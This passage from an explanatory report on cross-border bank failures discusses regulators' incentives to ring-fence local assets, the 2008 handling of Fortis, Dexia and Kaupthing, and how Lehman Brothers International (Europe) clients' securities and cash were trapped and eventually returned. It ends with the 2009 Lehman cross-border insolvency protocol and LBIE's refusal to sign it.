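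Ervin also found that the first authority to ring-fence does well, because its subsidiary has protected local capital and can still draw on the group's central reserve. Once other authorities do the same, the reserve is gone and every country is worse off. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides act in their own interest and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits a series of bank failures better than a single one, because in the worked example the host authority comes out ahead even after the freeze destroys assets in the home country. It would have reason to regret the freeze only if other authorities later did the same to banks from its own country.

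In a separate model, Faia and Weder di Mauro found that bondholders generally bear higher costs when authorities ring-fence or otherwise fail to cooperate, and that banks respond by holding fewer foreign assets. Neither model includes the supporters' point that a regulator may supervise a local bank more closely if it expects to handle the failure itself. The two sides were also partly arguing about different times, since local reserves are most useful if banks build them up years ahead, while a sudden block on transfers does most harm in the middle of a crisis.

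### The Basel group's middle ground

The working group recommended a "middle ground". It expected authorities to ring-fence local assets in a crisis, whatever they had said beforehand, so it advised countries and banks to prepare by making the operations in each country resilient enough to cope when support from abroad stops.

The group also wanted national laws to be more compatible. If authorities in different countries could step in under similar conditions and with similar powers, each could more easily predict what the others would do. One such power is to create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the essential business of a failed one. The aim was to keep essential services such as payments running across borders. The failed bank did not have to survive, and its shareholders and, where appropriate, its creditors would take losses.

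A more ambitious alternative was a binding treaty that put one authority in charge of a whole failed group. Governments would have had to agree on how to share the cost, which authority would lead, how to treat debts between companies in the group, and how to align their deposit insurance. The working group thought governments were unlikely to reach a broad agreement on sharing costs and could not enforce one if they did. It was more hopeful about deals within one region or for one bank.

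Some economists thought that only a binding deal would work. Schoenmaker, in *Fighting financial protectionism*, argued that voluntary cooperation is bound to break down in a crisis because so much money is at stake. *Resolution of international banks* attributes a similar view to Goodhart and Schoenmaker, that governments must commit in advance to share the burden. The Basel group largely agreed about the problem but doubted that governments would accept a binding deal.

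The middle ground is persuasive as a forecast because it does not require any authority to act against its own country's interests. But capital and cash that must stay in each country cannot go where they are most needed, so banks bear some of the burden of ring-fencing even in years when nothing goes wrong. The middle ground also leaves the incentive to ring-fence largely intact, which is one reason regulators later set up Crisis Management Groups.

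### How home and host countries differ

In the worked example, the two authorities were equally capable and differed only in their assets and debts. Carmassi and Herring describe three differences between home and host countries that can cause conflict even if their laws match.

Home and host authorities can differ in resources. If one has too few skilled staff or too little money to do its part, the other cannot safely rely on it. They can also differ in financial infrastructure, which includes accounting standards, auditors and courts. A host authority that distrusts the home country's accounts has less reason to accept an assurance that the parent is sound, and if it distrusts the courts there, it has less reason to send assets to that country.

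The difference in exposure between the home and host countries is perhaps the most important factor. A subsidiary's failure may be a disaster for the host country but a minor matter for the parent, for example if a small part of a global bank holds much of a small country's savings. The home authority might then let the subsidiary fail even though the host authority needs it to survive. In other cases, the subsidiary matters greatly to the group but little to the host country's economy, so the host authority has less to lose from a freeze.

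### Fortis, Dexia and Kaupthing

In the weeks after Lehman's collapse, European governments had to deal with three other international banks. They broke up Fortis, supported Dexia jointly, and handled Kaupthing largely country by country.

Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with a large subsidiary in Luxembourg. The European Commission put its balance sheet at €974 billion in June 2008, much larger than Lehman's. In 2007 Fortis joined two other banks to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and by the following summer investors doubted that it could pay for its share. In the last week of September, large clients withdrew their deposits, other banks stopped making it overnight loans, and it had to borrow from Belgium's central bank. Managers in Luxembourg were unsure whether they could open the following Monday, according to Delano's *2008 rescue of Fortis and Dexia*.

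On Sunday 28 September, after emergency talks with the president of the European Central Bank, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion, DW's *Shotgun Nationalization* (2008) reported. According to *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, Belgium promised €4.7 billion for the Belgian bank, the Netherlands €4 billion for the Dutch one, and Luxembourg €2.5 billion for the Luxembourg one. So even in the joint plan, each government paid only for the bank in its own country.

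The plan lasted five days. Depositors kept leaving, and the Dutch authorities could not find a private buyer for Fortis's Dutch businesses. On 3 October the Dutch government bought all of them, including Fortis's share of ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion. On 5 October Belgium announced that it would buy the rest of the Belgian bank and sell 75 per cent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Fortis's shareholders had not approved any of these deals, and in December a Brussels court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and required a shareholder vote. The shareholders rejected the sale at first, and it closed only in May 2009, on new terms.

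Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together and shared information for years, but the Basel Committee found that they interpreted the information differently and disagreed about how urgent the situation was. The Dutch government paid for what it took, which was milder than a freeze, but the purchase still ended Fortis as a cross-border bank.

Dexia was formed in 1996 by the merger of a Belgian and a French bank, and had a large business in Luxembourg. It had bought long-term bonds with short-term loans and was losing money on an American insurance subsidiary. At the end of September 2008 it raised €6.4 billion, with €3 billion from public and private investors in Belgium, €3 billion from those in France, and €376 million from Luxembourg. Dexia still needed to borrow, so on 9 October the three states agreed to guarantee its funding jointly. Belgium took 60.5 per cent of the guarantee,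 France 36.5 per cent and Luxembourg 3 per cent.

The percentages broadly reflected how much of Dexia each country's public authorities and institutional investors owned, so the governments did not have to invent a way to divide the cost during the crisis. This ownership also meant that each country's own institutions would lose money if Dexia broke up. The central banks cooperated to manage the strain on Dexia's central pool of cash. The guarantees helped only temporarily, and Dexia needed another rescue in 2011, when Belgium bought its Belgian bank.

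Kaupthing was an Icelandic bank with branches and subsidiaries in thirteen other jurisdictions. It had €58.3 billion in assets at the end of 2007 and earned about 70 per cent of its operating profits abroad. Many of its foreign customers had opened high-interest savings accounts online. Iceland's central bank lent it €500 million, but by early October the country's other two large banks, Glitnir and Landsbanki, were also failing, and the three together were too big for Iceland to rescue.

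The British authorities acted on Kaupthing before Iceland did. On 8 October the FSA decided that the bank's British subsidiary no longer met the conditions for running a bank, and a court put it into administration that day. The British government used public money and money from the deposit insurance scheme to move the subsidiary's online savings accounts to another bank, ING Direct. Iceland's regulator took control of the parent on 9 October and guaranteed domestic deposits in full. This sequence can support either side of the argument over ring-fencing, because Britain may have protected savers just in time or may have helped bring down a parent that was already in trouble.

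Germany's experience shows why a host authority may not trust a home regulator's assurances. On 8 October the Icelandic regulator said Kaupthing would give its German branch enough cash to cover all deposits. By the next day the regulator had taken over the bank, and BaFin, Germany's regulator, had stopped payments at the branch. Other countries then made their own arrangements. Finnish banks put up €100 million to repay Kaupthing's depositors in Finland, and Sweden's central bank lent to the Swedish subsidiary.

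The Isle of Man fared much worse. Kaupthing's bank there belonged to the British subsidiary, and about half of its assets were a claim on that subsidiary. Some 10,000 depositors were owed about £840 million, but only about £100 million remained on the island and more than £590 million was frozen in Britain. The island's government offered up to £150 million in partial compensation, equal to 7.5 per cent of the island's annual output. One host authority suffered because another, Britain's, had protected its own depositors.

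### When states cooperated

Belgium and Luxembourg took part in the rescues of both Fortis and Dexia within the same two weeks. Fortis was broken up while Dexia stayed whole, so the two countries' laws and general willingness to cooperate cannot explain much of the difference.

A better explanation is what each government stood to lose from a break-up. Dexia's public owners in Belgium and France would have lost part of their investment. The Dutch government, by contrast, could take over a complete set of Dutch businesses, including ABN AMRO, which Fortis had bought only the year before. Delano reports that the original rescue plan had required Fortis to stop integrating ABN AMRO. Most of the Dutch businesses' value would probably survive a split, which Bolton and Oehmke would describe as a high λ.

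The form of the support probably also mattered. Under the Fortis plan, each government funded its own local bank and could take it over without first unwinding a shared liability. For Dexia, the three states had jointly guaranteed the group's borrowing and already agreed on each state's share. They also announced their support together, whereas the Dutch and Belgian supervisors of Fortis disagreed about how much danger the group was in.

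Cooperation also required governments with enough money to do their part. Belgium, France and Luxembourg could credibly promise Dexia's lenders that they would be repaid, but Iceland could not do this for Kaupthing, and no host country offered to do it instead. A host authority has little to gain by waiting if it knows the home state cannot pay.

These three cases suggest that states are most likely to keep a failing group intact when a break-up would cost each of them more than its contribution, when they can quickly agree on each state's share and on how urgent the danger is, and when all of them can pay. This is at best a rough guide, since only one of the three cases was a success. Belgium may also have pushed harder for a joint solution for Dexia because the Fortis plan had just failed.

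In Lehman's case, the United States could have paid, but the New York Fed supported only LBI. Nobody offered the host authorities a guarantee or a share in a joint rescue, so they had no such offer to weigh against freezing local assets.

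## How client money and securities were trapped in London

LBIE held cash and securities for thousands of clients around the world when it entered administration on 15 September 2008. Clients lost access because the administrators first had to work out which assets belonged to clients and which to LBIE, and then recover them from banks, exchanges and other Lehman companies. Some clients also discovered that, under contracts they had signed, they no longer owned the assets they had left with LBIE. Japan's regulator had ordered Lehman's Tokyo company to keep such property in the country, but no British authority gave LBIE a similar order.

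### How prime brokerage worked

A hedge fund invests money for institutions and wealthy people, often with the help of loans, and may bet on prices falling as well as rising. Most hedge funds have few administrative staff, so they hire an investment bank as their prime broker to carry out trades, look after their securities and lend to them. LBIE ran about 1,300 prime brokerage accounts. A typical one worked like this:

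1. The fund left its shares and bonds with LBIE, which usually placed them with another institution for safekeeping.
2. LBIE lent the fund cash to buy more securities, or lent it shares to sell in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Everything in the account served as collateral for these loans.
3. LBIE took some of the fund's securities for its own use. It could sell them, lend them to someone else or pledge them for loans of its own. Bankers call this reuse rehypothecation.
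4. LBIE then owed the fund equivalent securities, meaning the same number of the same kind, but not the original ones.

LBIE's computers calculated every day how much of each client's portfolio LBIE could reuse, according to Pearson, one of its administrators. When LBIE decided to use particular securities, it moved them from the client's account to its own. These securities gave LBIE collateral for its own borrowing, which could lower its borrowing costs and allow it to charge clients less. In return, clients took the risk that LBIE would be unable to find equivalent securities later.

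### When a client was an owner and when it was a creditor

When a broker fails, a client that still owns its securities can claim them ahead of the broker's creditors, once it has paid any debts they secure. A client that is only a creditor has to share what the estate can pay with the other creditors.

PwC noted that LBIE used both "title" and "charge" agreements with its prime brokerage clients. Under a title agreement, the client transferred its securities to LBIE outright and was a creditor from the start. Under the more common charge agreement, the client still owned the securities and LBIE held them as collateral. If LBIE reused any of them, the client generally became a creditor for those securities. Clients were usually only creditors for their cash balances too, because this cash did not count as client money under the standard contract.

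In the United States, the SEC's customer protection rule allowed a broker to reuse a client's securities worth up to 140 per cent of what the client owed it, and required the broker to keep the rest in custody. British rules in 2008 set no such ceiling, so LBIE could reuse as much as the client's contract allowed.

Suppose a fund leaves securities worth $100 million with its broker, borrows $30 million, and the broker then fails.

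| Securities the broker has reused | What the fund still owns | What the fund can claim as a creditor, after subtracting its loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million, which it can collect after repaying the $30 million | Nothing |
| $42 million, the American maximum | $58 million | $12 million |
| All $100 million, under a British contract with no limit | Nothing | $70 million |

The fund's net position is $70 million in each case. If creditors eventually recover half of what they claim, the fund loses nothing in the first case, $6 million in the second and $35 million in the third.

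Some clients of LBI in New York had also signed agreements with LBIE in London. Accounts with LBIE generally came under British rules, so an American fund did not necessarily have American protection.

A court later had to decide who owned the cash, such as interest and dividends, that arrived from clients' securities after 15 September. In October 2009 the High Court ruled that under LBIE's standard agreement, clients kept their property interest in both the securities LBIE held as custodian and the cash derived from them, according to the summary in Maitland Chambers' *In The Matter Of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2009). *LBIE Final Report October 2025*, by LBIE's last administrators, Grant, Kelly and colleagues (2025), puts the cash at about $1.2 billion. The ruling did not help clients whose securities LBIE had already reused, because LBIE no longer held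 those securities for them.

### Why clients could not collect what they owned

LBIE's records were the first obstacle. Staff had not reliably updated them since 11 September, and LBIE's systems recorded trades as complete on the date they were due, even if nobody had delivered the securities. The administrators had to reverse entries for thousands of failed trades before they could tell what was in an account. Information about hedge funds' positions was spread over eight computer systems. LBIE had no central store of contracts and kept some in paper files off site.

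The securities were with about 100 custodians, exchanges and clearing systems. Most of these had cut off the administrators' online access, and some would not say what they held. LBI also held some of the securities, including US Treasury bills that LBIE kept through LBI's account at the American central depository. Once LBI was also insolvent, an LBIE client that owned a Treasury bill could have to wait for both estates to agree that the client owned it.

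Many clients also owed Lehman money. LBIE often had the right to keep a client's securities until the client paid its debts to LBIE, and some contracts extended this right to debts owed to other Lehman companies. The administrators needed to know what each client owed across the group, including to companies run by foreign insolvency officials.

Working out those debts was slow because the clients' trades were still changing in value or being closed. LBIE had around 5,000 master agreements for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. By early October it had received about 2,500 default notices from clients and trading partners. The sender of a valid notice could end its trades and calculate a single sum due to or from LBIE. Pearson said that in his experience these calculations were often inaccurate, so the administrators would have to check each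 one against market prices.

He estimated that each client's claim could take 50 to 100 hours to resolve, or 70,000 to 140,000 hours in total. He also warned that there might not be enough property to meet every valid claim. If the administrators gave the first clients everything they asked for, later ones might get less than their share.

The administrators also had a personal reason to be cautious. They signed contracts as LBIE's agents, without personal liability, but English insolvency law allows a court to make an administrator repay money or compensate the estate for a breach of duty. They could therefore be personally liable if they carelessly gave a client securities that belonged to LBIE's creditors or to someone else. Working slowly and carefully greatly reduced that risk, but clients bore most of the harm from the delay. Even when a judge finally released LBIE's administrators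 in 2025, the release left room for a claim of this kind to emerge later.

To reduce the danger, the administrators asked the High Court on 7 October 2008 to approve a common procedure for all clients. The FSA had reviewed the procedure. A separate team would collect the data, establish who was claiming what and identify legal questions for the courts. A small committee would look out for hardship cases. The court made the order, which gave the administrators a judge's authority to deal with clients in an orderly way instead of putting those who complained most first.

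### The hedge funds go to court

RAB Capital wanted two US Treasury bills back, but its request for an urgent hearing failed in September. The bills were worth about $50 million, or 95 per cent of RAB's assets, according to the law firm CMS's *Moratorium upheld by Court in Lehman administration* (CMS Law-Now, 2008). RAB argued that several funds would run short of cash without the bills or their proceeds. But it was unclear which Lehman company had custody of the bills, according to Mondaq's *Lehman´s Terms*.

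On 3 October four investment funds with managers in the United States made a more modest application. They were LBI customers that had prime brokerage and lending agreements with LBI, LBIE or both, and LBIE held some of their securities when it failed. The administrators had given them some information about those securities, and the funds asked the court to order fuller answers.

Mr Justice Blackburne, who had also heard the administrators' application in October, dismissed the case on 24 November. He said that an administrator must balance the interests of creditors as a whole against legitimate questions from individual clients. The court would not supervise an administration day to day unless the administrator had done something plainly wrong, and nobody alleged this, according to New Law Journal's *Company law* (2008). Mondaq's *Collateral Trapped Is Collateral Damage In The Wake Of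 The Lehman Brothers* described the decision as part of a "non-interventionist stance" by English courts, which had now refused both a client that wanted its property and clients that mainly wanted information.

The funds' complaint was reasonable, because a pause in legal action is usually meant to stop creditors from dividing up a company's property, and these clients said the property was theirs. A fund that cannot find out what it owns also has trouble valuing its portfolio or telling its investors what to expect. However, the administrators had to verify what belonged to the funds, and answering four clients in detail would have taken staff away from the reconciliation that all clients needed. The judge's approach probably made the process faster for clients as a group, but it did not help a fund that could not survive the wait.

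### Client money and the Bankhaus deposit

FSA rules required a firm to hold client money on trust, meaning for the clients' benefit and separately from its own money. A firm using the "normal" approach paid clients' cash straight into a special client bank account. A firm using the "alternative" approach could receive the cash into its own "house accounts". Each business day, it then calculated how much client money it should have held at the close of the previous day, and moved cash into or out of the client accounts to match.

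LBIE used the alternative approach, which was convenient for a large firm with many payments each day. If a client sent $5 million on a Wednesday, the money would go into a house account, and LBIE would set aside the same amount on Thursday. If LBIE failed on Wednesday night, the client's money would still be mixed with LBIE's own.

LBIE made its last calculation on the morning of Friday 12 September, so it had not set aside money that arrived after the close of business on Thursday. A few days' delay would have caused only a limited gap. The much larger problem was that LBIE had apparently failed for years to recognise large sums as client money, including money from other Lehman companies. According to the law firm Orrick's *The Lehman Client Money Litigation* (2014), LBIE could account for about $2.16 billion in its client accounts when it collapsed, several billion dollars less than clients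 later claimed.

Even the client money that LBIE had properly set aside was not all available. The firm had approved 24 banks to hold client money, but it had deposited "at least US$1 billion" with Lehman Brothers Bankhaus, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012). Bankhaus was a German sister company that depended on the same parent, and BaFin stopped its payments on the Monday. Grant and colleagues say the deposit was half of all the client money that LBIE held from before the administration.

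Under the FSA's rules, the failure of a firm triggered a "primary pooling event", in which the firm's client money went into one pool and clients shared it in proportion to their entitlements. The failure of a bank holding client money triggered a "secondary pooling event". If both happened, the rules for the firm's failure applied, so no client had to bear the whole Bankhaus loss just because LBIE had put that client's money there.

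The rules did not make clear which money belonged in the pool or which clients could share in it, and in 2009 the administrators asked the courts to decide.

### The Supreme Court divides the pool

A simple example shows what the clients were fighting about. Suppose LBIE owed Clients A and B $100 million each in client money. It set aside the full amount for A but nothing for B, though $20 million of B's money could still be identified in a house account.

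| Approach | Client A receives | Client B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Only clients with segregated money share the pool | $100 million | $20 million, if B can trace it |
| All clients share all identifiable client money | $60 million | $60 million |

Both approaches leave the clients a combined $80 million short, which they can claim as ordinary creditors. The approaches differ in which client bears the shortfall. If half of A's $100 million were stuck at Bankhaus, the second approach would at first give each client only $35 million.

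The High Court judge chose the first approach in 2009, but the Court of Appeal chose the second in August 2010. In *Lehman Bros. Int. (Europe) (In Administration) v CRC Credit Fund Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal was concerned that under the judge's ruling, a client could lose its protection because of the firm's poor controls. The clients with segregated money appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled against them on 29 February 2012.

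All five judges agreed that LBIE held client money on trust from the moment it arrived. Otherwise, the money would have stopped belonging to clients on receipt and become theirs again a day later, when LBIE set it aside, which would have been an odd result for rules intended to protect them.

The court also decided, by three to two, that the pool included identifiable client money in house accounts, and that a client's share depended on how much LBIE should have set aside for that client. The majority thought the wording of the rules slightly favoured sharing on this basis but did not settle the matter, so they looked at the rules' purpose, which was to give all clients a high level of protection, as European law required. They said it would be arbitrary for a client's protection to depend on whether the firm had set the money aside properly.

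Lords Hope and Walker dissented on both points. Lord Walker called a trust without segregation "a very precarious form of protection", because money in a mixed account soon becomes impossible to trace (quoted in CMS Law-Now, *The Supreme Court Ruling on client money*, 2012). He also objected that the ruling would take money from clients who reasonably thought LBIE had put it safely aside, and use it to compensate clients whose money LBIE had not segregated. Lord Dyson, in the majority, replied that LBIE's breach of the rules was exceptional, and that every client's interest in the trust had always been subject to the pooling rules.

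The dissenters' view would have given clients a stronger reason to ask whether their broker was segregating their money. But most clients could not see LBIE's accounts or even tell which approach it was using. The majority's view treats clients more equally when a firm breaks the rules, but makes segregation less reliable for those whose money is segregated.

The clear winners were clients whose money LBIE had failed to set aside, including some Lehman companies. UKSC Blog's *Case comment in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe in administration* notes that they could share in the pool without the painstaking work of tracing their money. Tracing would have been difficult for many of them. If a client's $10 million went into a house account and the balance then fell to $3 million, the client could trace no more than $3 million, even if the balance later recovered. It could trace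 nothing through an overdrawn account.

Clients with segregated money lost part of their prior claim to it, and everyone faced delays. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, the administrators could neither return client money nor fully settle related claims until the Supreme Court ruled. Because the Supreme Court's ruling was based on assumed facts, the administrators still had to go through clients' contracts afterward to calculate each entitlement.

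The administrators found ways for some clients to avoid the wait. In April 2010 they offered to repay client money claims below $10,000 in full, and paid off 229 clients. They later allowed clients to exchange uncertain client money claims for ordinary unsecured claims. By September 2013, 765 clients had exchanged claims of about $3.38 billion.

Clients who kept their claims received 23.2 per cent in April 2013, 25 per cent in June 2014 and the remaining 51.8 per cent, plus interest, in August 2018. Ordinary creditors had received the full amount of their claims by the end of April 2014. The clients with special legal protection waited over four years longer for full payment than creditors without it.

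The Bankhaus dispute caused part of the delay. LBIE began legal proceedings against the bank in December 2009, and the two settled only in March 2014. Bankhaus accepted LBIE claims worth about €0.8 billion and dropped its own claim for about £0.6 billion.

### The failed scheme and the Claims Resolution Agreement

Securities needed a different solution from client money, because each client might own different securities and the administrators had to settle thousands of individual disputes about ownership and debts. They wanted to use a scheme of arrangement, an English procedure in which creditors vote on a deal. If a large enough majority approves and the court agrees, the deal also binds those who voted against it.

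In 2009 the courts ruled that they had no power to approve a scheme of arrangement for client assets. Such a scheme can bind a company's creditors, but people reclaiming their own property do so as owners, not creditors. The clients' strong legal position therefore made a collective deal harder to reach, because a majority of owners could not use a scheme to override the rest.

In November 2009 the administrators instead offered clients a contract called the Claims Resolution Agreement. It set out a common way to deal with their claims and took effect after clients holding more than 90 per cent of the eligible assets by value accepted it. It could not bind clients who refused to sign, but the administrators no longer had to negotiate from scratch with nearly everyone else. They set an initial deadline of 19 March 2010 for clients to submit claims to assets.

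High acceptance is understandable, since a client that refused could expect an individual dispute with no obvious end. The agreement still took more than a year to arrange, and clients then had to wait for the administrators to check competing claims and recover the securities. In 2011 the administrators returned about £1.9 billion of assets after dealing with duplicate and invalid claims. LBIE recovered about another £2 billion through a settlement with Citibank that June.

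Disputes with other Lehman companies also tied up securities. LBIE had bought some for its affiliates and then used an internal process, called RASCALS, that affected who owned them. The administrators held back about £1.1 billion of cash and securities while the courts settled the question. In October 2011 the Court of Appeal decided that most of the disputed securities belonged to LBIE, which made the £1.1 billion available to its general creditors.

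### The settlement between LBIE and LBI

The largest group of missing client assets was in New York, where LBIE had held securities for its clients through LBI. Clients could not collect these securities directly. LBIE had to claim them from LBI's trustee and then divide what it recovered among its clients.

LBIE made one claim against LBI for its clients' assets and another for its own. In September 2010 the trustee partly rejected LBIE's own claim of about $8.9 billion, treating part of it as an ordinary debt with no special priority. In May 2011 the trustee put the clients' claim at about $8.3 billion, and LBIE objected that October. The trustee had good reason to question the claims, because anything LBI gave up as customer property would be unavailable to its other customers.

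The two estates agreed in principle in October 2012 to resolve all claims, worth around $38 billion in total. The agreement became binding in February 2013 and took effect in June, after court approval. LBIE recovered more than $9 billion for its clients. For its own creditors, it obtained about $0.5 billion in cash and about $1.7 billion more by selling an ordinary claim against LBI.

LBIE still needed its clients to agree on how to divide the $9 billion. It again proposed a contract, and clients holding about 95 per cent of the eligible claims by value accepted it. In September 2013 they received around $7.8 billion, the full value of their claims as defined by the deal, less an amount held back for possible American taxes. They received another $0.92 billion in 2014, once the tax position was clear. A final payment in June 2015 brought the total to 110 per cent of the agreed value.

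The two estates took over four years after the collapse to reach an agreement in principle, even though neither gained much from the delay. Each had a duty to its own claimants, and neither could safely concede anything until it understood the accounts between them. Britain later created a special insolvency procedure for investment firms to speed up the return of client assets, but the procedure could not force a foreign estate to release them.

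### Full payment and the cost of waiting

LBIE's ordinary creditors received four payments:

| Date | Payment for each £1 of claim |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2012 | 25.2p |
| 21 June 2013 | 43.3p |
| 25 November 2013 | 23.7p |
| 30 April 2014 | 7.8p |

A surplus remained, but creditors spent years in court over how to divide it. One issue was whether they could claim extra for the pound's fall in value since 2008, which might have cost LBIE about £2.5 billion. The Supreme Court decided in 2017 that they could not. In June 2018 the courts approved a scheme of arrangement for the surplus. The procedure was available this time because the people dividing the money were creditors.

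Creditors were due simple interest of at least 8 per cent a year from the start of the administration. At that rate, a creditor with a £100 claim had earned about £38 by April 2014, but most creditors received their interest only in July 2018, often after tax. The £38 earned no interest while they waited.

Ordinary creditors received about £17.7 billion, including some £5 billion in interest. LBIE also repaid, with interest, its subordinated debt, which ranked behind ordinary creditors, and paid about £552 million to its shareholder, another Lehman company. Clients got back more than £23 billion in securities, investments and cash. The administrators' fees and expenses came to almost £1.1 billion, and lawyers cost another £488 million. Because creditors received everything due to them, much of this money would probably otherwise have gone to the shareholder.

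The High Court ended LBIE's administration on 8 October 2025, a little over 17 years after it began. The judge, Hildyard, called the administration "remarkably successful" in *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration) & Ors, Re* (2025). LBIE moved into solvent liquidation to deal with a few remaining matters. The administrations of all the British Lehman companies had returned about £43 billion, according to *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* (Octus, 2025).

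The administrators returned an impressive amount of money, but too slowly for some of LBIE's hedge fund clients, which needed their property within a week. These funds might owe money to withdrawing investors, and they could not sell securities held at LBIE to pay them or to limit losses as markets fell. Interest compensated creditors for waiting, but it did not reopen funds that had closed or reverse the effects of trades they had been unable to make.

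Although the claims were paid in full, not all of LBIE's original creditors recovered everything. In 2012 the administrators offered creditors with claims of up to £150,000 an immediate payment of 90 per cent, and 854 accepted. From April 2016 the administrators held auctions for creditors who did not want to wait for the court cases over the surplus, and 453 creditors sold claims worth more than £550 million. The buyers received the interest on those claims when LBIE paid it two years later.

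## How the separate insolvency proceedings were coordinated

By mid-2009, officials in some 16 jurisdictions were running more than 75 insolvency proceedings for Lehman companies, according to UNCITRAL's *Practice Guide on Cross-Border Insolvency Cooperation* (2009), a handbook from the United Nations body for trade law. Carmassi and Herring put the eventual number at more than a hundred. LBIE's administrators were the best known of these officials outside the United States. Others were liquidators or regulators, and new managers ran LBHI under a New York court's supervision. Each had to recover as much as possible for one company's creditors, and most needed records, staff or money that somebody else controlled.

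The officials running the separate proceedings first tried to agree on common principles, but the administrators of LBIE, Lehman's main European company, refused to join. Most of the later progress came from deals between individual estates and from a 2011 plan for LBHI, the American parent company, and its bankrupt American subsidiaries.

### Who kept the records

Lehman's staff had shared information through 2,700 software applications spread across its subsidiaries, and a company cut off from the rest of the group could lose track of its own business. Carmassi and Herring note that the sale of one Lehman company included crucial data centres. The other Lehman companies, and the officials now running them, lost access to basic information about who owed what to whom.

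Tony Lomas of PwC blamed the Barclays sale for much of the trouble in New York. He told The Independent that the sale had "disenfranchised" the American officials, because their estate no longer owned vital information. The Americans answered that the sale had saved jobs. They also had little time, since a brokerage that is still trading loses customers quickly. LBHI and Barclays agreed to provide each other with services during a transition, but LBHI's managers then depended on a buyer that had its own business to run.

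PwC kept more when it sold LBIE's business to Nomura. About 2,500 employees moved to Nomura for a nominal price of $2, while LBIE kept its fixed-income division, its building and ownership of much of its data, which Nomura could use. A year later, about 400 Lehman veterans were working at the old headquarters alongside up to 300 people from PwC. Lomas called keeping this infrastructure a "masterstroke". He was judging his own work, but in the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from dealing with the collapse of Lehman Brothers*, LBIE's lawyers at Linklaters also credit the Lehman staff who stayed.

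A likely reason for PwC's better terms is that LBIE had already stopped trading, whereas Barclays was buying a business that had to open the next Monday with its systems working. Extra time does not explain the difference, because both sales took about a week.

Keeping the data in London did not help everyone. City A.M.'s *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman* reports that LBIE held documents that smaller European Lehman companies needed for their own proceedings, as well as about a third of the group's roughly $630 billion in assets. Officials elsewhere therefore wanted a lot from LBIE, which made PwC wary of general promises to cooperate.

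### The 2009 protocol

Insolvency lawyers already had a tool for this kind of problem: the cross-border protocol, an agreement, often with court approval, on how officials in different countries will work together. Zumbro (2010), in *Cross-border Insolvencies and International Protocols*, traces the modern version to the 1991 failure of Maxwell Communication, a British media company with most of its assets in the United States. Maxwell's English administrators needed the consent of an American examiner or the American court before borrowing money or filing a reorganisation plan. The two sides eventually produced matching plans, and creditors approved both.

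The Maxwell case involved two courts and one parent company. Zumbro writes that Lehman's protocol was the first to cover more than three jurisdictions. Talks on it began about a month after LBHI filed for bankruptcy. Officials from several countries signed the Cross-Border Insolvency Protocol for the Lehman Brothers Group of Companies on 26 May 2009, and Judge James Peck, who oversaw LBHI's bankruptcy in New York, approved it on 17 June.

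The protocol covered these matters:

- **Communication:** how officials, courts and committees of creditors would contact each other and share information.
- **Assets:** how officials would preserve property in which people elsewhere had an interest.
- **Creditors' claims:** how to stop a creditor from filing in several countries and collecting the same debt twice.
- **Claims between Lehman companies:** a procedure for officials to settle what their companies owed each other.
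- **Separate deals:** officials remained free to make their own agreements with one another.

The protocol had no legal force. UNCITRAL explains that the laws of the participating countries differed too much for an enforceable agreement, so the signatories made a statement of intentions and guidelines instead. LBHI's lawyer, Richard Krasnow, told Judge Peck that anything officials agreed under it might still need a court's approval. Zumbro adds that no bankruptcy court can compel another country to apply its law, and that judges in some civil-law countries may be unable to approve a protocol at all. A non-binding text avoided these problems, and officials could follow it without signing. However, nobody could use it to force an unwilling estate to hand over documents or money.

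An article in the International Bar Association's *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009) complained that the protocol did more for officials than for creditors. If a company owed one Lehman company $1 million and was owed $1 million by another, it usually had to pay its own debt in full, then wait years for perhaps a few cents on the dollar. The article argued that such companies should be able to cancel one debt against the other, which lawyers call triangular set-off. This would have helped those companies, but the Lehman estate that was due the $1 million would have lost it. That estate's own creditors would then have received less, so an official with a duty to them could hardly have agreed to set-off voluntarily.

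Accounts differ on who signed the protocol. The International Bar Association article lists the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* adds Japan and Switzerland. But Krasnow told the court in June that the estates in Japan, Switzerland and Bermuda had not signed, according to a Reuters report in The Royal Gazette, *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing with foreign entities*. His statement is probably more reliable, at least for that date. All the accounts agree that LBIE did not join.

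### Why LBIE's administrators refused to sign

In an April 2009 report to creditors, LBIE's side said the protocol was too broad and could place "a very significant burden on LBIE". Lomas told City A.M. that it would also give other Lehman companies unrealistic expectations of the access and information they would get, which would lead to disputes later. He added that PwC had already reached satisfactory agreements with the parties that mattered.

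The protocol was not binding, so PwC could presumably have signed it and ignored any request that cost too much. But Lomas said that signatories would take on "moral obligations" that could interfere with PwC's independence and its duty to LBIE's creditors and clients. His concern had some basis, since an administrator who had promised to cooperate might have to explain to a court in New York why they had refused a request, or to creditors in London why they had spent money on one.

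The Americans were annoyed. Krasnow called LBIE's absence a "showstopper", InvestmentNews reported, and Judge Peck said its position appeared to be "getting in the way of a global initiative". Peck had no authority over English administrators, so when he approved the protocol he could only say that he would like them to attend its first meeting, in London that July.

PwC's decision made sense for LBIE's creditors. LBIE would probably have answered more requests than it made, and it could seek what it needed from New York through separate negotiations. The decision mainly disadvantaged smaller estates that needed LBIE's records and had less to offer in return.

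It is hard to say how much delay the refusal caused. LBIE and LBI took until October 2012 to agree in principle on what they owed each other, but the protocol would not have settled the amounts. Other cases suggest that the text of a protocol matters less than how many estates there are and how much they disagree. Masonite, a Canadian manufacturer, finished its reorganisation in 85 days under a single plan and a protocol between two courts. The telecoms company 360Networks had a similar protocol, but its Canadian and American proceedings went ahead with little reference to it.

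### Why each payout depended on the others

Lehman's central treasury had left its companies owing one another large sums, which made it difficult for any official to work out what creditors would receive.

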